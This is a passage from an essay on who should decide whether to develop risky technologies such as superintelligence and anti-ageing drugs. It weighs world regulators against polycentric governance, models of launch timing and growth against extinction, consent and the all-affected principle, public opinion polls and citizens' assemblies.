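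The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence. But the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first approach in the draft still starts from the usual limit on false positives.

These studies support adjusting the veto to the stakes more than abolishing it. They also provide an argument against a single world regulator. Grabowski and Wardell could estimate the losses from American caution only because Britain had made its own decisions, which gave them a comparison.

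### The danger of a world authority

To stop a technology everywhere, an international body would have to be able to detect and halt forbidden work in any country. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worries that such power could lead to totalitarianism. He explains why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last: foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union and China loosened their controls after Stalin and Mao died, under less committed successors who could see that freer countries were richer.

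A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer neighbours for its people to envy. Better surveillance would help it find opponents, and life extension could keep its first dictator in power indefinitely.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but they show how much protection he thinks independent countries provide.

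An agency that licenses one technology would have far less power than a world government. The Seabed Authority has struggled to discipline even one mining company. The danger such an agency poses depends on how much it would have to monitor. Inspecting large data centres would intrude on a few companies, whereas preventing anyone from making a dangerous pathogen might require surveillance of laboratories and even homes.

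Capture is a more ordinary risk, in which established companies persuade a regulator to write rules that suit them and keep out competitors. Stirling also thinks that established interests are the most likely to capture regulators, but he sees this as a reason for precaution, because precaution makes officials consider options and evidence that those interests would prefer to ignore. Decentralised action may not keep power dispersed either, since a race to build advanced AI could leave one company or government far ahead of everyone else.

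### Many overlapping rule-makers

Rules do not require a single authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make rules. In the early 1970s, she and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis that had small police departments with similar neighbourhoods patrolled by the large city force. The small departments generally served residents better. In later research in other American cities, she found that large organisations were still useful for specialised work, such as running crime laboratories.

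Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) challenged the belief that people sharing a pasture or fishery will ruin it unless the state takes control or somebody owns it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom and her colleagues also studied more than 200 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that farmer-run systems generally produced more food and shared water more fairly than government-run ones. In arrangements that lasted, users could usually help change the rules, monitors watched for cheating, and penalties started small and grew for repeat offenders.

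For *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom chose small cases, shared resources with 50 to 15,000 users, and she included failures. Villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, could count each other's cows, and anyone who cheated had to keep living among their neighbors. AI developers cannot watch each other's training runs as easily. Ostrom later argued that cities, regions and countries should start cutting emissions without waiting for a world climate treaty, but she did not expect local efforts alone to be enough.

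Polycentric governance can also conflict with the argument against vetoes. One body's mistake does limited damage when each body makes rules only for its own members, but if each can block a project for everyone, adding more bodies makes the delays worse.

### Defence and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make decentralised action safer by changing which technologies arrive first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, although he says the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. It means speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. These technologies help people protect themselves, so they have less need of a powerful authority to protect them.

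Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the hardest challenge to this programme. Some weapons may have no affordable defence, and a defence that does exist may come too late. None of these technologies would protect a city from Bostrom's home-made nuclear bomb. Some defensive work also helps attackers. A program that finds software flaws for owners to fix can find the same flaws for a hacker.

Buterin accepted part of this criticism in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He argued that if superintelligence could be only a few years away, people would have to slow dangerous technologies as well as accelerate good ones. He preferred to begin with liability, but suggested being ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if that proved too weak. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, which would have to approve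 all the chips or none. So even a leading advocate of decentralisation would accept global authorisation in an emergency, if nobody could use it to favour particular companies or countries.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer defence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to find uses for a new technology and reorganise around it. This should leave time to respond to problems, so they favour resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Better detection of disease outbreaks, for instance, would be useful whether or not an AI model had helped somebody make the pathogen. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would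 make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by concentrating AI in a few hands.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI very quickly. Slow adoption by other businesses also does little to restrain a laboratory that uses its own models to build better ones. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), theahura thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can.

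Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main position but qualified it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (July 2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) called for more evidence on how likely this is. They described resilience as the most neglected defence and said it must become central.

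That is a large exception, because many people who want global controls fear self-improving AI in particular. Better outbreak detection and more secure software would be useful either way. But resilience requires time to recover from one failure before the next, and rapid self-improvement could remove that time.

### Harms that teach nothing in time

The case for letting many actors decide is weakest when mistakes cannot be undone. Trial and error works because people survive the errors and learn from them. If each trial of a technology has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, there is a 60% chance that the first fifty trials will all go well, and people could easily come to believe that the technology is safe. But the chance of getting through two hundred trials without a disaster is only 13%.

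Harms that are slow or hard to notice cause a milder version of this problem. The painkiller Vioxx was sold in the United States from 1999 until 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. Doctors and regulators learned from the mistake, but only after those patients had been harmed.

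Thierer's position is most vulnerable when a disaster would be irreversible. He wants clear evidence of actual harm, "not merely hypothetical" harm, before governments restrict a technology, but they might not have that evidence until the disaster happens. Sunstein is more willing to make an exception. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposes a narrower precautionary principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, while still counting the costs and risks of the precautions.

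Those precautions can also do irreversible harm. Patients can die waiting for a drug to be approved, and a lasting world tyranny might be as hard to escape as any technological disaster. Even where the danger justifies an international veto, the body that holds the veto should have narrow powers that expire unless governments renew them.

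## How does the cost of waiting compare with the risk of disaster?

Waiting for collective permission is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough to make up for the benefits people lose in the meantime. The reduction needed depends largely on whether people who don't exist yet count as much as people alive today.

### If future people count fully

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. A century's delay would then lose roughly 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

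Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future would last one billion, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it. Human extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 1%. That reduction is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years, or more if the future is longer. Any delay people could realistically cause would be far shorter.

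The same reasoning applies to what Bostrom calls existential risks, which include anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. A permanent ban could do this. If waiting cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but adds a one-point risk of permanent stagnation, it does not reduce the total existential risk.

Many people reject the assumptions that creating a happy person is a benefit comparable to helping someone who already exists, and that welfare in a billion years matters as much as welfare today. Utilitarians usually accept the second assumption, but the argument depends heavily on it. If welfare counts for 1% less each year, cutting a small risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay.

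### If only people alive now count

A person-affecting view holds that extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, and doesn't count the loss of people who would have been born later. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance speed against safety, because people who die of old age before a cure arrives never benefit from it.

As an illustration, suppose that a technology would end death from ageing but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 0.75% of people die each year, and for simplicity the technology would have saved them all. Let *r*₀ be the risk of disaster now, *r*₁ the risk after a wait of *T* years, and *d* the yearly death rate. Somebody alive today has a chance of 1 − *r*₀ of getting the long life if the launch happens now, and (1 − *d*)ᵀ(1 − *r*₁) if it happens later. Waiting pays if the second number is bigger, which means that

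*r*₀ − *r*₁ > (1 − *r*₀) × [1/(1 − *d*)ᵀ − 1].

With a five-year wait, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (1/0.9925⁵ − 1), or about 3.5 percentage points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from 10% to below about 6.5%.

| Version of the illustration | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|
| 10% risk, 0.75% die each year, five-year wait | 3.5 points |
| One-year wait | 0.7 points |
| Ten-year wait | 7.0 points |
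| Starting risk of 50% | 1.9 points |
| Starting risk of 1% | 3.8 points (impossible) |
| 2.5% die each year | 12.1 points (impossible) |
| The technology would save only half of those who die | 1.7 points |

Two of the answers are impossible because they require reducing the risk by more than its total. Even if waiting made the technology perfectly safe, it would be worth waiting at most 14 years if the starting risk is 10%, and at most 16 months if it is 1%.

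The formula leaves out the ordinary years that people enjoy while they wait. This matters little if the technology gives them very long lives. If it gives them 1,400 years, for example, counting the ordinary years lowers the main answer from 3.5 points to about 3.1.

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a more detailed calculation of this kind for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost all intellectual work. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 without it. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day.

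If the choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is startling, but it says nothing about whether to launch this year or in five years' time. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. It is then best to wait until the risk has fallen to

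(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk is already lower than this, there is no reason to wait. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then buys little. With very fast progress, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are best when the initial risk is high and progress is somewhere in between.

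Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% so that the average person has 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Both figures can be right because most people alive today will die several decades from now. For a delay of a few years, though, the lower rate is much more accurate, and using it changes the answer a great deal. The table applies his formula to both rates, assuming safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

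| Initial risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years |

People should launch once the risk falls to 19% at the higher death rate, or 6% at the lower one. The longest delays in the last column are too long, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise. But Bostrom's simple model still makes short delays look considerably worse than they are.

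His more elaborate versions change the results less. Caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, and so does valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. Expecting life after the launch to be much better favours going sooner. Old, sick or poor people have more reason to hurry than young, comfortable people, so giving priority to the worst off also shortens the wait.

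The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study it before releasing it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build that system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

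### Do people alive now care only about themselves?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper leaving out future generations, particularly since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people take them seriously. He also argues that Bostrom ignores what people alive today want. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI disaster they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent.

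Bostrom answered similar criticism in the LessWrong discussion of his paper. He doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a reasonable moral position. He also said governments behave more as if they care about their current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive has a good life. Another commenter doubted that most people care much about the distant future, pointing to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change.

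The critic's distinction matters because even moderate concern for the future changes the answer. In the five-year illustration, suppose that humanity's future after the people now alive matters as much as all of their long lives combined, and that a short delay doesn't harm it. The cut in risk needed to justify waiting then falls from 3.5 points to 1.7, or to 0.3 if the future matters ten times as much as those lives. Someone can therefore reject the claim about 10 million years and still want a much safer launch than the person-affecting calculation requires.

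### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because the growth is ten times the risk. For an average American, a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, so they should eventually stop using AI.

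How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. Jones also considers utility that levels off towards a ceiling. In a standard version, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

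In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and a γ of 1.01 makes utility almost logarithmic.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

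When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people have little use for most of it. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value in this model as extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy to 200 years.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The increase seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but in Jones's model the choice is between adopting the AI now and never having it, so refusing it means shorter lives for every later generation. If people can adopt it later, a delay does almost no harm to future generations and might prevent a disaster that would keep them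 from existing.

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

People can also spend money to reduce the risk of disaster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He runs ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how much spending reduces it. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1% of GDP a year, even when he places no value on future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best amount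 is zero, mostly because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Safety spending also makes any given delay more useful.

### How a delay can fail

A delay helps only if people use it to make the technology safer. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of AI safety research removes. In his main scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. Even if developers devote all their computing power to safety, this takes 17 months at the productivity he assumes. If research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months his scenario allows for all of development. A pause also prolongs people's exposure to models already in use.

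That exposure is one reason a halt isn't necessarily safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any dangerous technology exists, further progress can lower the total risk by producing solutions sooner and making societies rich enough to pay for safety. They find that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but it doesn't show that the most dangerous project should go ahead on schedule.

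A less careful developer might also take the lead. Suppose that in the original illustration, waiting five years would cut a careful developer's risk from 10% to 5%, but a rival with a 30% risk might launch first at the end of the wait. A 6% chance of this would cancel the benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leading AI developer could pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtook it. But the model assumes a 12-month catch-up time, so its result is weak evidence for that figure.

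Some actors may also be less careful because they care only about themselves. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks. Better safety techniques could then lead such an actor to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

A serious objection to an open-ended ban is that a temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Competition would probably end most pauses, but a strict worldwide ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue. If a five-year wait would cut the risk in the illustration from 10% to 2%, a 5% chance that the wait never ended would still make waiting worse than going ahead for people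 alive now.

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk, and nobody has a good one. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model as "completely made up". He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Gan's scenario starts at 75%. The case for waiting five years may depend on a difference of three or four percentage points, which is far too small for anyone to measure at present, so the models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

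Average life expectancy can also hide who benefits. If only a tenth of people received Bostrom's 1,400 years and the rest kept their usual 40, the average would be 176. By his now-or-never test, a risk of up to 77% would still be acceptable, although nine in ten people would be risking their lives with nothing to gain. Commenters on LessWrong worry about a worse result, in which humanity survives the launch but a few powerful people control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else permanently.

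### A therapy that can't kill everyone

An anti-ageing drug, by contrast, has almost no chance of destroying humanity. Suppose it would save everyone who now dies, but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. By the formula above, waiting would be worthwhile for at most about 70 minutes, even if it removed the danger completely. Catastrophic risk is therefore almost no reason to delay such a drug.

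The drug could still harm people who take it, so trials remain worthwhile. How long someone should wait for the results depends on their chance of dying in the meantime. Bostrom uses a death rate of about 0.07% a year for healthy 20-year-olds, so one who waited ten years would have a 0.7% chance of dying first. An 85-year-old might face more than ten times that risk in a single year, and could reasonably take the drug much earlier.

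Such a drug would also let people be careful about AI with less risk of dying while they wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then postpone superintelligence for 50 years with about the same risk of dying before it arrives as they would face today by waiting less than ten years.

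## Who has the right to decide for everyone?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Even if an AI company calculated correctly that a launch would lengthen the average life, it would still be risking the lives of eight billion people, almost none of whom had agreed. Whether it may do so is a question of legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions for other people, regardless of how those decisions turn out.

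### A say for everyone affected

The main argument for a common decision is the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The idea has roots in a Roman legal maxim that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, thinks the principle appeals to political theorists because it expresses a basic intuition about democracy, that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Without one, they may have little control over what happens to them.

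An AI company can't give consent on everyone's behalf. Its customers accept its terms only for themselves, and its shareholders can risk only their own money. A government has a better claim to speak for its citizens, at least if they can vote it out, but a Kenyan farmer can't vote out the government of the United States. *Malleable Morality* quotes the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme, who thinks expert committees can delay premature uses of a technology, but only inclusive deliberation can make decisions about humanity's future democratically legitimate.

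It is hard to work out who counts as affected by a decision. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin showed that giving a vote to everyone a decision actually affects is circular, because whom it affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. If the world voted down a dangerous training run, the run would endanger nobody abroad, so foreigners would turn out to have had no claim to vote on it. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and he accepted that nearly everyone in the world would then have a vote on nearly everything.

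*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to set the boundaries between groups of voters. This is a serious problem for a decision about a town's parking charges, but much less so for one about a technology that could kill everyone, because everyone would then have a claim to a say under any reading.

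It is harder to say who should have a vote on an anti-ageing drug. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* offers a narrower version of the all-affected principle, based on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. Under that version, a foreigner whose investments might lose a little value because other people live longer would probably have no vote.

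The people affected by a decision may also not all deserve an equal say. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more votes on decisions that affect them more, or giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. Either system could give an 85-year-old more influence than a 20-year-old over whether to allow an anti-ageing drug.

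Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that the principle doesn't require us to include people who will live several generations from now, because we can't affect them. This is hard to accept when the decision could determine whether any such people will exist.

### Liberty and the missing electorate

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to act, or stop her from acting, only to prevent harm to others, a rule known as the harm principle. If a woman understands the dangers of an experimental ageing drug and wants to take it, a world assembly has no more right to stop her than her neighbours do. Mill also denied that other people's distaste for what someone does counts as an injury.

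The harm principle gives AI developers much less protection. Mill thought liberty doesn't protect an act that carries "a definite risk of damage" to other people. A developer can reply that the risk isn't definite because nobody has measured it, but Mill was writing about drunken soldiers and unpaid debts, and he gave no reason to think that a risk of killing everyone should have to meet the same standard of proof.

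Even if everyone has a right to a say, there is no world electorate to exercise it. In the UN General Assembly, Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. States with about 8% of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its resolutions. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16%, can block them alone. Many of the governments that vote in these bodies have never won a free election.

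People with the power to decide have little reason to share it. Goodin recalls in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 did not then help workers get it, because more voters would have diluted their own influence.

These are good reasons to doubt that a vote at the United Nations would express what humanity wants. But they don't give whichever company is ready first the right to decide, because the world didn't elect that company either.

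People who want a veto also have to justify its effect on those the technology would have helped. If 60% of the world voted to ban an ageing drug, many of the other 40% would die sooner because of how others voted. The ban would stop a willing company from selling the drug to patients who accept the risk to themselves. Someone hoping that superintelligence will cure her cancer has a weaker complaint, because everyone else would share the danger. Her interest still counts, but it doesn't entitle her to risk their lives.

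### Does every risk need consent?

If people had an absolute right to refuse every risk that others impose on them, nobody could drive a car or fly a plane over a town. A single refusal among eight billion people could stop any project. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A vote may be a fair way to settle the disagreement, but it doesn't solve this problem, because if 90% of the world accepted a risk, about 800 million people would still not have consented.

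One answer is to require consent only above some threshold of risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable and suggests an upper limit of one in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower estimate of existential risk from AI in the survey Jones cites is 5%. Even spread over fifty years, that would be about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit.

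Thresholds for the risk to each individual don't account for whether everyone could die at once, or for how small risks add up across projects. If eight billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death each year, about 8,000 of them will die annually. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies together, each person's risk is the same, but humanity could end. A thousand projects that each carry a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster carry a combined chance of about 1%. Limiting that total again requires a collective decision, about which projects may use up part of it.

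Another answer is to compensate the people a technology harms. This can work for lost jobs or damaged crops, but not for a disaster that kills everyone. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may also be owed compensation when they are forbidden to do something risky. If society forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might hurt someone, it should make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. By the same reasoning, people who win a ban on superintelligence might owe something to the patients it could have helped, such as more money for ordinary medical research.

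Sven Ove Hansson's answer, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), seems the most promising. He thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, since most people create the danger and benefit from the roads. A company whose AI puts everyone in danger but mainly enriches its owners would fail it. Sharing the gains widely would help, but people would still disagree about whether the system was fair, and the company shouldn't be the one to decide.

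These answers suggest that small, widely shared risks don't need a worldwide decision. A substantial chance of killing everyone does, if any risk does.

### What the public says

Some campaigners want public support to be a legal condition for building superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people soon signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises companies for going ahead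 without "broad public consent".

Public buy-in is hard to define, like the "broad societal consensus" that scientists wanted before anyone edited a baby's genes. The Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how many people are enough, or who counts them.

The institute also polled about 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, according to a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. That wording invites agreement, and the institute was campaigning for a ban.

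More recent American polls also show unease, but not always support for a ban. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) describes another poll that month, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

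These polls covered only Americans. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 28,333 adults in 24 other countries, along with separate American samples. The survey asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life and whether they trusted various governments to regulate it effectively. The table gives the median across the 25 countries.

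| Question | Answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life | More concerned than excited | 34% |
| | Equally concerned and excited | 42% |
| | More excited than concerned | 16% |
| Trust to regulate AI | Own country | 55% |
| | European Union | 53% |
| | United States | 37% |
| | China | 27% |

Whether this amounts to buy-in depends on the measure. If buy-in means being mainly excited about AI, no more than three in ten adults in any country have bought in. If it means trusting one's own government to handle AI, 89% of Indians have bought in, compared with only 22% of Greeks. But only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, so their answer may reflect their view of their government more than their view of the technology.

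These results are a problem for both sides. People mostly trust their own governments more than the two countries that lead in AI, so they might not welcome a world regulator that either country dominated. But they don't seem to want companies to decide alone.

Later surveys also found differences between countries. A nine-country poll of nearly 14,000 people found that opinion divided more by geography than by ideology, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was a common fear in another international poll, but the gap between countries was growing. The result of a world vote would therefore depend heavily on each country's weight.

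### Asking people after they have studied the question

Polls mostly record quick answers. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public, usually chosen by lottery, hear from experts and campaigners and discuss the issue before making recommendations. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a worldwide assembly of at least 100 people. It argued that the assembly could give global rules some legitimacy because the world has no elected representatives at that level. The opening question might be "Should there be global principles for the regulation of genome editing technologies?" The assembly's report would have no legal force.

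Participedia's *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021) describes a plan for 24 to 100 participants to meet for five days after a series of national events. Juries met in Australia and Britain, but the global assembly has produced no results and does not appear to have met.

The British jury shows how much the wording of a question matters. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), the jury spent four days in September 2022 considering whether there were "any circumstances under which a UK Government should consider changing the law" to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. The organisers chose 21 people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions, so the jury did not represent Britain as a whole. *Benefits and limitations of public participation in decisions about science*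 (2024) reports that 17 voted yes, but that jurors complained the word "any" made it difficult to say no. One said she voted yes because she wanted a well-informed public debate before scientists ran ahead, which is hardly permission to edit embryos.

Better selection may not be enough to fix this. In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) now warns that random sampling doesn't necessarily produce a representative conversation. He suggests including extra people with uncommon views and people with a stake in the outcome. That could improve the discussion, but it also gives more power to whoever picks the participants.

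Choosing ordinary people from around the world is at least practical. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective*, organisers of an assembly on food and climate used an algorithm in September 2025 to pick places on a world map, weighted by population, and then recruited members by lottery. The campaign for a Citizens' Track on AI wants similar assemblies to become part of international AI governance.

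*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global assembly to help slow the AI race. It compares the race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but goes after the hare if he doubts the others will stay. AI companies and governments therefore need to know that their rivals are holding back too. Landemore and Tang think this requires inspections and a witness all sides trust, and that an assembly independent of companies and governments could be that witness. But its members would have to rely on technical inspectors to know whether anyone was cheating, and rival governments would have to believe nobody had influenced it.

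### Restraint by the builders

AI developers could also promise not to use their power to decide everyone's future. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for this in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thinks it would be wrong for a small group to use a powerful AI to impose its own idea of a good future. If developers have to act to prevent a catastrophe, he thinks they should still leave humanity as a whole to decide what comes next. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of such AI, but he doesn't expect one and doubts that a committee would design the AI well.

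His advice concerns what developers do if they succeed. It doesn't give them permission to risk failure, since people who die in an AI disaster gain nothing from the developers' modest plans for the future. A promise of restraint is also hard to enforce once the developers who made it control something more powerful than any government.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky call for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Soares can consistently ask for both, because builders would need permission to put everyone at risk, and even with permission they would have no right to choose everyone's future.

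## Whose permission does life extension need?

An anti-ageing drug would endanger far fewer people than superintelligence, but it needs many more official permissions, none of them international. One of the best-known anti-ageing trials has official agreement but can't start because it lacks money. Other treatments reach patients even though no regulator has approved them for ageing.

### Who can stop the drug

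Research on ageing usually starts with cells and animals, so the people who fund that work are the first who can stop a drug. The US National Institute on Aging, for example, funds three laboratories to test promising compounds in mice, but they can't test every compound that scientists propose.

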